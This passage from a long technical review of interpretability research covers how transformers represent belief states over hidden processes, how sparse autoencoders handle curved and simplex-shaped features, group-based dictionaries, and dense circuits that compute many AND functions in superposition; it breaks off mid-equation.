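Suppose two independent three-state processes run side by side. The pair has nine combinations of states, so a belief about the pair is a list of nine probabilities. But if the beliefs about each process are independent, each of the nine is a product of one probability from each process, so the six probabilities for the separate processes contain the same information.

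The number of dimensions saved by representing each process separately grows quickly with the number of processes. For five three-state processes, the joint belief has 3⁵ = 243 entries that add up to 1, so it varies in 242 dimensions. Five separate beliefs vary in two dimensions each, or ten in total.

In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) tested which version transformers learn. They combined three Mess3 processes with two called Bloch Walks. According to Simplex, the research organisation behind much of this work, an HMM would need infinitely many states to generate a Bloch Walk. But predictions of its output depend on a point in a plane, as they do for Mess3, so the dimensions add up in the same way. Each combination of the five processes' outputs became one of 432 tokens, and a token's number did not reveal the individual outputs.

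The number of dimensions needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance in the activations fell from about 100 at the start of training to 11 at the end. By this measure, separate beliefs would need 10 dimensions and a joint belief 135. The main network's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, which left little room for a joint belief, but networks with 480 gave similar results.

Shai and colleagues found each process's subspace by varying that process's output while holding the other four fixed. The five subspaces were nearly perpendicular by the end of training. The separation was already present in the token embeddings, before the first layer.

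The separation also persisted when the processes influenced each other in a chain, as long as the tokens gave enough information to keep the beliefs independent. Shai and colleagues then broke this condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. Because an observer cannot tell which tokens are random, and a random token is uninformative about all five processes at once, the beliefs about the processes become linked. Keeping them separate then loses information.

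When 20 per cent of tokens were random, the activations still ended up close to the ten-dimensional solution. At higher noise levels, they first shrank to about ten dimensions and then slowly expanded as training continued. The separate version is evidently easier for transformers to learn, even when it predicts less well. Recurrent networks also tended towards it, but less consistently.

### Agents that react to each other

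*Beliefs in Feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to two interacting agents. Each agent is a small random process with its own hidden memory, and its behaviour depends on the tokens it receives from the other. The paper proves that if an observer's beliefs about the two memories start out independent, they stay independent as long as the observer sees every token both agents emit. The agents affect each other only through those tokens, so once the observer has accounted for them, knowing more about one memory reveals nothing about the other.

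A transformer trained on the tokens from such a loop represented both beliefs linearly, with an R² of at least 0.992 for each. The researchers then replaced its belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence. This closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the original predictions and the ideal predictions for the edited belief. The result shows that this network uses its beliefs, which the 2024 study had not tested, although the method didn't work well for every process.

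They also connected two to five agents in a ring. With N agents, separate beliefs need at most 8N dimensions, while the joint belief needs up to 9ᴺ − 1. For five agents, these limits are 40 and 59,048. With three or more agents, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance was within one of the number predicted for separate beliefs. For five agents, a joint belief would have needed 124 dimensions to explain the same share of the variance.

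Hiding one agent's tokens removed much of this advantage. In another loop, an observer who saw everything needed only eight dimensions, but one who saw only one agent needed about 22. Transformers trained on the partial record also used more dimensions than those trained on the full record, averaging 27 rather than 16. Real text usually leaves out much of what produced it, so a language model's estimates will probably separate only partly.

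### Several possible sources

Training text comes from many sources, but each document usually comes from only one. In *The geometry of nonergodic composition*, Ray, Riechers and Shai imitated this by generating each sequence from one of two Mess3 processes with different settings. Both processes used the same three tokens, so no single token revealed the source. An ideal observer has to estimate both which process is running and its current state. That gives six probabilities, which vary in five dimensions because they sum to one.

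Suppose the first process has a probability of 0.9 and the belief about its state is (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). Its three entries in the full list are then 0.9 times these numbers, and the other process's three entries sum to 0.1. As the evidence for one process grows, its triangle grows and the other shrinks towards zero. Ray and colleagues found this pattern in a trained transformer, where a linear map recovered the six probabilities with an R² of 0.985, compared with about 0.45 for an untrained network.

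Ray and colleagues call the result "sparse dense subspaces". After enough tokens, only a few sources have much weight, but the network uses every dimension of the subspace for each of those sources. This is close to the amended version of superposition that Engels and colleagues proposed for circles, but Ray and colleagues derived it from the prediction problem before looking for it in a network.

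### What a sparse dictionary gets wrong

The triangle's corners, measured from its centre, lie in the same three directions, d₁, d₂ and d₃, as in the first example of superposition, but the directions overlap for a different reason. In that example, unrelated features had to share two dimensions, whereas the overlap here reflects the fact that a higher probability for one state must mean lower probabilities for the others. Adding dimensions to the residual stream would not remove this overlap. Shai and colleagues see this as a challenge to the idea behind SAEs that features would all be perpendicular if a network had enough dimensions.

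A dictionary with exactly the right corners could still give the wrong probabilities. Under the one-direction assumption, the three probabilities could be treated as the strengths of three features, so that the activation, measured from the centre, is p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + p₃d₃. But these directions add up to zero, so subtracting the same amount from all three strengths gives the same point. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the code (0.303, 0.541, 0) over (0.355, 0.593, 0.052), because its total strength is lower. This code leaves out state 3, and its other two numbers are not probabilities.

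The belief also meets Engels and colleagues' definition of an irreducible feature. It can't be split into two independent coordinates, which would fill a rectangle, because the beliefs have the threefold symmetry of the triangle. They are also too spread out for a large share of them to lie on one line.

The sparsity assumption fails because the outputs of Mess3 never completely rule out a hidden state, and the network represents a belief about every process at every token. In the network trained on five processes, about ten coordinates are therefore almost always non-zero. As with circles, an SAE can reduce the number of active latents by tiling each triangle with many latents, but each latent then represents a region of the triangle instead of one of the quantities in the belief.

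The sum assumption can still hold, because the activation is approximately a sum of five points, each in its own subspace. Ehrlich and colleagues support this with an intervention that replaced one agent's belief and left the other's in place.

### Recovering known beliefs with an autoencoder

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs directly on a mixture like the one in the factoring experiment, with three Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walks. The method has three steps:

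1. Train an SAE on the activations of a small transformer.
2. Group latents whose dictionary directions lie close to the same low-dimensional subspace.
3. For each group, fit a simplex with a second autoencoder, which describes every point as a mixture of a few corners.

With the best settings, which used an SAE with 256 latents and 12 active at a time, each of the five processes matched a different group. A linear map from each group predicted its process's belief with these R² values on new data:

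| Process | R² |
|---|---|
| Mess3, first version | 0.89 |
| Mess3, second version | 0.72 |
| Mess3, third version | 0.31 |
| Bloch Walk, first version | 0.55 |
| Bloch Walk, second version | 0.58 |
| Mean | 0.61 |

The groups corresponded to the right processes, but the individual latents tiled the simplices rather than corresponding to hidden states. One latent in the best group was active near one corner of each Mess3 triangle and at the centre of the Bloch Walks' discs, while another was active near the opposite edge and around the discs' rims. So even the best group contained latents that responded to several processes.

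The transformer also predicted only 7.1 per cent of tokens correctly, compared with 0.2 per cent for random guessing. The inaccuracy in the beliefs may therefore come partly from the transformer and partly from the SAE. Levinson did not report how well a linear map from the full activations would predict the beliefs, which would have helped to separate the two sources of error.

The results for SAEs were less favourable in X's four-state networks. Clustering the activations into four groups gave an estimate of how often the process moves between hidden states. Using an SAE's code instead of the clusters did not improve the estimate in the easiest of three settings and made it worse in the other two. But X tested only one SAE design, with 128 latents and very little training, so the result is weak evidence about SAEs in general.

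### Candidate simplices in Gemma-2-9B

Levinson then applied the method to Google's language model Gemma-2-9B, using an existing SAE with 16,384 latents. Nobody knows which hidden states a language model should track, so there were no correct beliefs to compare the results with. The search produced 13 groups of latents that fitted a triangle or tetrahedron well. When Levinson grouped the latents at random, three groups passed the same geometric screening.

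A group of latents can fit a triangle without representing a mixture of three possibilities. The latents might instead divide up some property of the text, with one active on first-person passages, another on third-person passages and so on. In that case, Levinson argues, the best single latent should predict the model's output as well as the position in the triangle does. If the group does represent a mixture, a position between the corners should carry information that no single latent has.

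To test this, Levinson took 50 tokens whose predicted probabilities varied widely and used linear regression to predict each one, first from the position in the simplex and then from each latent separately. In 5 of the 13 groups, position predicted significantly better than the individual latents near the corners or in the interior, and in two of those five it did so in both places. It did not do so in any of the three random groups.

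This comparison is weaker than it looks. A position in a triangle has two independent coordinates, while a latent's activation is a single number. A circle tiled by many latents could therefore pass the test without representing probabilities, because its two coordinates would predict more than any single latent. A fairer comparison would use all the latents in the group together. The comparison also included only three random groups. Since 11 of the 16 groups failed, all three random ones would fail about 29 per cent of the time even if real and random groups were equally likely to pass. Two of the random groups also had around 50 latents, compared with at most 26 in the real ones, which gave the best single latent a better chance of predicting better than the coordinates.

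Levinson also pushed the model's activations towards different corners and used another language model to judge whether the text changed as expected. Eight of the 13 groups had labels clear enough for this test. They scored between 0.12 and 0.42, and the random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36. Only one real group scored higher than the best random group.

That six-latent group had also passed the prediction test near the corners. Its corners seem to represent third-person, first-person and second-person text. But the judge recognised the supposed second-person text only 7 per cent of the time, and the clearest steering effects were between the other two corners. The evidence is therefore strongest for a line between first and third person, which a single direction could represent. Inside the triangle, the best single latent predicted better than the position did.

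The group with the most consistent predictive advantage contained 26 latents and had no clear meaning. Levinson treats all these results as preliminary, and they don't yet show that Gemma represents probabilities over hidden states.

### Using dictionaries to find subspaces

In Levinson's small transformer, the SAE was more useful for finding where each probability estimate was represented than for reading its value. It would make sense to take the same approach with a language model, using groups of latents to find candidate subspaces and then studying the activations within each one. If a language model's estimates are also laid out as simplices, a latent labelled "first person" might be active only when the model's probability for first person is fairly high, and the strength of its activation need not equal that probability.

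Discarding latents just because they are active on most tokens would also be a mistake. Shai and colleagues suggest that belief geometries may explain some of these latents, since an estimate the model constantly updates has no natural "off" value. A larger sparsity penalty would push an SAE to replace them with latents for narrower regions, which might look more interpretable but would hide the estimate.

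How much of this applies to language models depends on how they compress their estimates. The 2024 study points out that a full belief about natural language would need far more dimensions than a residual stream has. Using separate subspaces would greatly reduce that number, but a model might still have to overlap the subspaces or drop unlikely possibilities. Dropping possibilities would make its estimates sparser than those in these small networks.

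As a next step, Levinson proposes building text datasets in which the hidden variable is known. One way would be to generate documents from a few sources with known probabilities, as Ray and colleagues did with Mess3, and calculate the correct belief after every token. Researchers could then compare those beliefs with a language model's activations and with the features its SAE extracts from them.

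## What autoencoders do with mixtures of known curved shapes

The circles, helices and triangles in the earlier networks were mixed with whatever else each network represented. When an SAE described them badly, as in Levinson's test, either the SAE or the network could be the cause. Artificial data with planted features removes this ambiguity because it involves no network. If the planted features are curved shapes, only the one-direction assumption fails, so the results isolate what an SAE does with curves. These results apply to any network that contains curves, to the extent that its activations resemble the artificial mixture.

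### Curved features compete for latents

An SAE can always lower its error on a circle by adding latents, as the tiling arithmetic showed. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Eric Michaud, Liv Gorton and Tom McGrath asked how this affects the rest of the dictionary. They first fitted a single circle with 4, 8 and 24 latents. With more latents, each one fired on a shorter arc and the loss fell slightly, and it kept falling until the circle had dozens of latents.

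Their scaling model treats training as a way of dividing latents among features. It assumes that each latent serves only one feature and that the features lie in perpendicular subspaces. The average loss is then

loss = p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + …

where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents it gets, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on that feature with that many latents. The best SAE of a given size is the one whose division minimises this sum.

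If a feature is simply on or off, one latent removes most of its loss and a second doesn't help, so an SAE with N latents finds the N most common features of this kind. With a curved feature, each additional latent lowers the loss further. Suppose a circle of radius 1 occurs on one input in ten and has 16 latents, with one firing at a time. A seventeenth would lower the squared error on the circle by about 0.0015, or 0.00015 averaged over all inputs. Using that latent for an on-off feature of strength 1 that occurs once in 10,000 inputs would lower the average squared error by at most 0.0001. The SAE therefore uses the latent for the circle and misses the rare feature.

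For large SAEs, the number of features found depends on how quickly features become rare and how quickly the loss on a curved feature falls as more latents are used for it. Suppose the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a curved feature with n latents is proportional to n^−β. If β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the total number of latents, N. If β is less than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, an SAE ten times larger finds only about 5.4 times as many features.

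A single curved feature can greatly reduce the number of features an SAE finds. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case where only the most common feature was curved and β was far below α. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Circles are unlikely to cause this, because doubling the latents on a circle cuts the error to about a quarter, which makes β about 2. Hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions are more worrying, because Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for them, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents.

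These shapes all had a fixed radius. When the researchers let the radius vary between 0.5 and 2, as it would if a feature's strength varied, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension. Those latents probably point both ways along each axis. A likely reason for the plateau is that the encoder compares each dot product with a fixed threshold. A latent with a threshold of 0.9 fires within 26 degrees of its direction at radius 1, within 63 degrees at radius 2, and never at radius 0.5, so it can't pick out one stretch of the curve. The researchers tested ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, the latter of which keep a latent off until its input passes a learned threshold. The limit may not apply to a TopK encoder, which ranks latents against each other, because the radius need not affect the ranking.

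Michaud and colleagues found no clear sign of the problem in real SAEs. If many latents crowded onto one curve, each would point in almost the same direction as its nearest neighbour. Few latents had such a close neighbour in SAEs trained on Google's Gemma-2-2B. Some of these SAEs had 10 to 100 latents whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97, but in the one they examined, those neighbours never fired. Close neighbours were more common in an SAE for the image classifier Inception-v1, where they may just be duplicates. The check would miss moderate crowding, since evenly spaced latents on a circle only have neighbours with a similarity above 0.97 when there are at least 26 of them.

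The researchers also tried to estimate α from how often Gemma's latents fire. The frequencies fell with rank at exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, which they interpreted as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But their own formula gives an exponent of −(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative, which is the harmless case. Latents also need not fire as often as the true features occur, so α remains uncertain.

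### Capture, tiling and dilution

The same number of latents can divide up a shape in different ways, and Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish several in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* Like Engels and colleagues, they model an activation as a sum of points from a few shapes, each in its own subspace. The subspace may have more dimensions than the shape. For example, a circle is one-dimensional, because one angle specifies a point on it, but it lies in a two-dimensional plane.

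| Regime | Latents used for the shape | Latents active at one point |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | At most one per dimension of the subspace | The same group everywhere on the shape |
| Dilution | Many more | Several, many of them shared with nearby points |
| Tiling | Many more | One or a few, different in each region |

Bhalla and colleagues call the last row "shattering" and use "tiling" for both shattering and dilution.

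They also proved that k latents can capture a shape under certain conditions. Suppose the shape lies in a k-dimensional subspace, and the dictionary contains k latents whose directions span it. Suppose also that the dot product of any two directions in the dictionary has an absolute value below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle and 1/7 for a torus that needs four dimensions. If the SAE reconstructs the shape with a small error, then those k latents alone can reconstruct it with an error of similar size.

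The theorem assumes that the right latents exist, so it does not show that training will find them. It also replaces the SAE's encoder with an idealised search that allows negative strengths. An SAE's latents are never negative, so two of them cover only a wedge of the plane. A full circle around the origin needs at least three. Among any three directions in a plane, two overlap by at least 1/2, which exceeds the limit of 1/3. A bias can shift the circle into the wedge, as in Engels and colleagues' SAE with two latents, but the shift remains when the circle is absent. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to an ordinary SAE with a circle that is usually inactive.

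### A benchmark with 48 shapes

To see what training does in practice, Bhalla and colleagues built a benchmark from eight kinds of shape: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls (sheets curled into a spiral), helices, discs and line segments. They made six versions of each, scaled them to the same average size and placed them at random in 128 dimensions. Every data point was the sum of points from four shapes, plus slight noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on 2 million of these points, allowing between 3 and 25 latents to fire at once.

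Each shape was scored by how well a small group of latents, about one for each dimension of its subspace, could reconstruct its contribution. Scores were highest when about four latents could fire. With fewer, unrelated shapes shared latents. With many more, each point activated several redundant latents, an effect called dilution.

The peak at four is surprising. The subspaces have 126 dimensions in total, or about 2.6 per shape, so describing a point on each of four shapes takes about ten numbers, and four active latents can't provide that many. The high score probably means that a few latents capture most of each shape, not that the same group fires at every point on it.

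The total of 126 also means all the shapes could barely fit into 128 dimensions without overlapping. Random placement made them overlap anyway, but a language model probably has to fit far more features relative to its size.

### Grouping latents after training

Someone who doesn't know the shapes has to work out which latents belong to the same shape. Engels and colleagues grouped latents with similar directions, but latents on the same shape can point in very different directions. If eight latents cover a circle evenly, each is 45 degrees from its neighbours and 180 degrees from the one opposite.

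Bhalla and colleagues used firing patterns instead. They recorded each latent as on (s = 1) or off (s = −1) and fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The term hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires. With all other latents held fixed, the coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to fire together and negative if they exclude each other. Holding the others fixed removes indirect links, so if latents A and B are correlated only because both tend to fire with C, the coupling between A and B is zero.

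The couplings within a shape should be mostly positive under capture, mostly negative under tiling and mixed under dilution. Since a strong coupling of either sign suggests a shared shape, the method ignores the sign when it forms groups. It then checks that the activity of each group has only a few dimensions. On the benchmark, the groups were cleanest when about 8 to 16 latents could fire, and decoding them recovered the geometry of all eight kinds of shape.

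### Dilution in Llama

The team then looked for known curves in Llama-3.1-8B. They varied one quantity at a time in a fixed sentence, such as the temperature outside or a person's age, and recorded the activations at layer 19. The activations formed what looked like smooth curves, and when the team moved an activation along a curve, the model's output on related tasks changed smoothly.

Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on the same layer, most with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and analysed those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. None of the designs seemed to favour capture. On average, adding latents kept improving a curve's reconstruction well past the number of dimensions in its subspace, which they interpret as dilution. On the curve for years, some latents fired on years ending in a particular digit, while others carried information about the decade.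 *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the research, describes a latent labelled as cold weather that covers one end of the temperature curve and a latent for extreme heat that covers the other.

The Ising method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias without any labels. It also found a group the team had not looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. In a comparison of similarity measures, Ising couplings and a simpler measure of how often latents fire together separated colours, days and temperatures well, but similarity between the latents' directions did not. That comparison used only three hand-picked latents per curve, so it doesn't overturn the results of the direction-based searches by Engels and colleagues and by Levinson, which did find known structures.

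Nobody knows the true features in Llama, so some of this apparent dilution may be legitimate. Latents can't be negative, so even an SAE that used as few latents as possible would need more of them than the subspace has dimensions. A smooth-looking curve also doesn't prove that the model uses a continuous feature. Gupta and colleagues found seven separate clusters for weekdays in the same model, which would justify seven latents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a similar circle that arises from compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features, for which twelve latents would be correct.

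### Each encoder design suits a different shape

Hindupur and colleagues worked out the region of activation space where each kind of SAE latent can fire, to show how an SAE's built-in assumptions limit what it can reveal. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires everywhere on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from all the others. A TopK latent fires when it is among the k strongest, so its region is wedge-shaped. This suits concepts that lie at different angles and all have the same number of dimensions.

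They tested this on clusters of points in a plane, some far from the origin and some close to it, with each cluster standing for a concept. No straight line could separate one of the inner clusters from all the others, so no ReLU or JumpReLU latent could isolate it. They scored each latent by F1, which is 1 if the latent fires on every point in the cluster and nowhere else. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on an outer cluster but never more than 0.5 on that inner cluster. A latent would score 0.5 if it fired on the whole target cluster and two others of the same size.

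The onion code from the recurrent networks has the same problem. A ReLU latent that fires on 0.1 × A, which means "A in second place", also fires on 1 × A, which means "A in first place".

On a different dataset, whose five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension. A k large enough for the highest-dimensional cluster would activate far more latents than the lowest-dimensional one needs.

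Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE, SpaDE, to handle both problems. It measures an activation's distance from learned reference points and can use a different number of latents for each input. It scored 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster. But their tests used concepts that never occur together, and Bhalla and colleagues proved that reference points of this kind can't separate shapes that add. If two circles are active together, each reference point has to represent a particular pair of positions. Covering each circle at 24 positions would take 24 × 24 = 576 reference points, while an SAE that adds the circles' contributions would need 48 latents. On Llama, SpaDE explained only about 62 per cent of the variance.

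### Whether better grouping is enough

Bhalla and colleagues argue that an SAE with a low reconstruction error must have preserved the geometry, so the remaining problem is how to organise its latents. Their comparison of SAEs supports this. Individual latents matched poorly between SAEs, but the relative positions of points along the same curve matched closely. A curve can be divided up in many equally good ways, which could also explain why SAEs trained on the same data often learn different latents.

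Preserving the geometry is easy, though. The original activations preserve it perfectly, and a dictionary with one latent for every data point would too. An SAE helps only if its latents make the curves easier to find than they were in the activations. An SAE that explains 85 per cent of the variance may also have lost the finer detail of a curve.

The same researchers warn against interpreting latents one at a time. "Cold weather" and "extreme heat" look like separate concepts in a list of latents, and nothing shows that they belong to one scale. Strengthening a single latent can also push an activation off the curve, into a region the model doesn't normally use, which may be why steering with single latents often works badly. Grouping latents helps, but many respond to more than one curve, which blurs the firing patterns that grouping relies on. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping a workaround,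 and Goodfire is developing new architectures instead.

### Dictionaries made of groups

The most developed alternative gives each dictionary entry several directions. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) uses an encoder that scores each group of directions by its overall strength and keeps the k strongest groups. Within a group, the coordinates can be positive or negative and have no separate sparsity penalty, so the SAE gains nothing by tiling. On a mixture of planted shapes, single groups recovered 93 to 97 per cent of the variance in each shape's contribution, compared with about 53 per cent for a TopK SAE.

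That comparison favours the new method because the data follows exactly the model that motivated it. The score also seems to match each shape with one dictionary entry, and a single direction can explain at most half the variance of a circle. Inception-v1 provides a more independent test, since earlier researchers had found neurons in it that detect curves at particular angles. SAE latents had divided the angles more finely, but one group covered all of them. In the vision model DINOv3, groups that could use up to 16 dimensions used only about three on average.

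Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested a similar design on GPT-2. They compared 4,096 groups of six directions with ordinary SAEs that had the same total of 24,576. Each result for the ordinary SAEs is the best of three designs:

| Measure | Groups | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the member of a family, such as which weekday | 86.2% | 68.9% |
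| Absorption in concept families (lower is better) | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Preserving GPT-2's predictions | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Predicting activity from a written description | 83.2% | 88.4% |

Absorption here means that the main latents for a concept fail to account for it and other latents do so instead. The groups did better on both measures of how well a concept stays together. They reconstructed the activations slightly less accurately and were harder to describe in words, perhaps because one group covers many related values. One group in GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, so a group may also combine several features.

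Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, cite a finding by Jerpelea and Ananthram that planted features can still split across groups. To address this, they use labelled objects to guide the training of a vision dictionary. For categories without labels, one selected group detected 66.1 per cent of the image crops that contained the object, compared with 59.2 per cent for a group dictionary that used the labels less extensively. The gain is modest, and the method requires knowing in advance which kinds of concept to label.

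### Feature splitting in large dictionaries

When a larger SAE replaces one latent with several narrower ones, that does not necessarily mean it has found more of the model's concepts, because the number of latents used for a curved feature depends partly on how many can fire at once. Dalili and Mahdavi proved that if a feature varies freely in d dimensions and only k < d latents can fire, the number of latents needed grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^((d−k)/k), where ε is the permitted error. For a six-dimensional feature, halving the permitted error multiplies this lower bound by 32 with one active latent, but only by 2 with three.

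In their experiment with planted subspaces, the number of latents used for a feature changed abruptly with the number allowed to fire on each input. When 64 could fire, a TopK SAE used about 32 latents for most of its reconstruction of a 16-dimensional feature, or two per dimension, as in Michaud and colleagues' test. When only 32 could fire, it used about 647. The feature was the same, so the extra latents reflected the SAE's settings. Allowing more latents to fire doesn't always prevent splitting, because the usual sparsity penalty favours extra directions even when a few would reconstruct the feature perfectly.

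Splitting can also happen when the true features are single directions arranged in a hierarchy, so splitting alone doesn't show that a feature is a curve. One could check by training several SAEs from different random starting points and comparing where the narrower latents begin and end. These boundaries should stay in roughly the same place if they separate distinct states, such as seven separate weekdays, but move if the latents divide a continuous curve with no preferred points.

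A large dictionary can also miss more features than its size suggests. If the real features include high-dimensional curves whose strength barely varies, most of the latents added to a larger SAE could go to common curves that the dictionary already covers. The lack of a latent for a rare concept would then be weak evidence that the model doesn't represent that concept, even if the SAE has millions of latents.

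## Dense codes in networks that compute many functions at once

A network can be hard to interpret even when its features are simple on-off variables, because the circuit that computes them may be dense, meaning that most neurons take part in most computations. Small networks trained to compute thousands of logical functions learn such circuits. Computing new features from ones stored in superposition is a separate problem from storing them and has tighter limits.

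### Computing AND for every pair of inputs

Suppose a network has 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, with only a few equal to 1 at a time. Its task is to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, which is 1 if both are 1 and 0 otherwise. There are 4,950 pairs. A single ReLU neuron can compute the AND of inputs v₁ and v₂ exactly, as ReLU(v₁ + v₂ − 1), so 4,950 neurons are enough.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, proved that far fewer neurons can approximate all the ANDs when the number of inputs is large. Their construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so a neuron is active only when at least two of its inputs are on. To read the AND of inputs 1 and 2, we average the neurons connected to both. If input 1 is on and input 2 is off, one of these neurons gives a false signal only when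 another input in its subset is on. Small subsets make this rare, and averaging reduces the effect of the false signals that remain.

With m inputs and d neurons, each connection exists with probability (log m)²/√d. The number of neurons needed grows as (log m)⁸ and the number of pairs as m², so the construction saves neurons only when m is very large. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* calculates that (log₂ m)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million inputs. With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the connection probability is 0.67 using natural logarithms, so the construction would not be sparse at that size.

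*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves that a fixed-depth network whose weights can be set to compute any ordered list of n ANDs needs at least about √(n log n) neurons. A layer can therefore compute at most roughly as many features as the square of its width, although it can store exponentially many. Apollo Research extended the theory from AND gates to whole small networks packed into a larger one, and found that the number that fit depends on the small networks' total parameters rather than their neurons.

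### The circuit that training finds

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network on the AND task to see what it would learn in practice. The network has 100 inputs, with exactly s on at a time. These feed d ReLU neurons, and a linear readout turns their activations into the AND of every pair of inputs. Newgas mostly used d = 1,000 and s = 3, and tried values of d from 20 to 10,000. Pairs with both inputs on are rare, so the loss gave equal total weight to pairs with zero, one and two inputs on. Training also included weight decay, which penalises large weights.

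The result was fully dense, with every neuron having a substantial weight on every input and contributing to every output. Each neuron's input weights took one of two values, in no apparent pattern. Typically about three quarters were 0.1 and the rest were −0.25.

For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups:

- A: weight 0.1 on both inputs (56 per cent of neurons)
- B1: weight 0.1 on input 1 and −0.25 on input 2 (19 per cent)
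- B2: weight −0.25 on input 1 and 0.1 on input 2 (19 per cent)
- C: weight −0.25 on both inputs (6 per cent)

With a bias of 0.05 and all other inputs off, a neuron in each group has these activations:

| Group | Both inputs on | Only input 1 on | Only input 2 on | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| B1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
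| Readout: 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For example, when both inputs are on, a B1 neuron receives 0.1 − 0.25 + 0.05 = −0.1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The last row is the AND of the two inputs.

If input 1 is off, its weight has no effect, so A neurons behave like B2 neurons, C neurons behave like B1 neurons, and the activations in the combination cancel. The same happens if input 2 is off. If both are on, the activations would still cancel without the ReLU, since 0.25 − 0.45 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0, but the ReLU removes the negative values and leaves 0.25.

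A third active input adds 0.1 to some neurons and −0.25 to others, in the same proportions in every group, so the cancellation still holds on average. In this idealised version with three inputs on, the expected reading is 1.05 for a pair that is on and 0 for every other pair. The errors come from chance differences between the groups, and averaging over more neurons reduces them. Each pair of inputs divides the same neurons into four groups differently, which is how 1,000 neurons can serve 4,950 pairs.

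Newgas estimated that the variance of the dense circuit's error is proportional to s²/d, so doubling the number of active inputs, s, would require four times as many neurons, d, for the same accuracy. Garg and colleagues found the same quadratic scaling for reading stored features with single dot products. In the sparse construction, the variance falls only with the square root of d, because each reading averages over few neurons. Newgas's estimate relies on approximations that Newgas did not prove, and it ignores constant factors, so it doesn't determine exactly when the dense circuit becomes better.

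### More neurons, more active inputs and random weights

With three active inputs, the network learned the same kind of circuit at almost every width. Narrower networks were noisier, but even very narrow ones could partly solve the task. With 10,000 neurons, each AND could have had its own neuron, with thousands left over, yet the network stayed dense. In an earlier post, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, Newgas suggested weight decay as the reason. Weight decay usually penalises the sum of squared weights. A single readout weight of 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while a hundred weights of 0.01, which have the same total, add only 0.01. Training can therefore favour a dense circuit even if it is slightly less accurate.

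The circuit's density depends on the inputs being sparse. When about ten or more inputs were on, the network began to learn cruder solutions, especially if it had no more neurons than inputs. In one, it output about 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs, so it gave about 0.8 when both were on but still gave about 0.4 when only one was.

Training the input weights mattered little. When Newgas froze them at random values and trained only the readout, the loss was worse by only a constant factor. Hänni and colleagues had already proved that a linear readout can recover all the ANDs from a sufficiently wide layer with random weights. Random weights work because they also produce the four groups of neurons, which respond differently to each combination of two inputs, and a readout can combine those responses into almost any logical function.

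In the table, for example, (20·B1 + 20·B2 − 40·C)/3 gives XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is on, although nobody trained the network to compute it. This may partly explain why other researchers have found that linear probes can read the XOR of apparently unrelated features from language models. Hänni and colleagues conclude that a probe may find a feature that the model never uses, and they extend the warning to features that SAEs find.

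### Did the compressed computation network compute anything extra?

Newgas's readout has many more weights than the neurons do, and the ANDs can be read out even if the neurons are untrained. A harder test is whether training makes a small layer compute more functions than it has neurons when a random layer would not be enough. Braun and colleagues seemed to have found such a case in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). Their network has 50 ReLU neurons and must compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1. The obvious solution is to give 50 inputs a neuron each and ignore the rest, which leaves an average squared error of 0.0833. The trained network had a lower error, so it appeared to compute more than 50 ReLUs.

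Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an accident in the design. The network first embeds each input along a random direction in 1,000 dimensions, and a residual connection carries the embedded inputs straight to the output. Random directions in that many dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so each output also picks up a little of the other 99 inputs. Bhagat and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to training the 50 neurons alone on different labels:

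y = ReLU(x) + Mx

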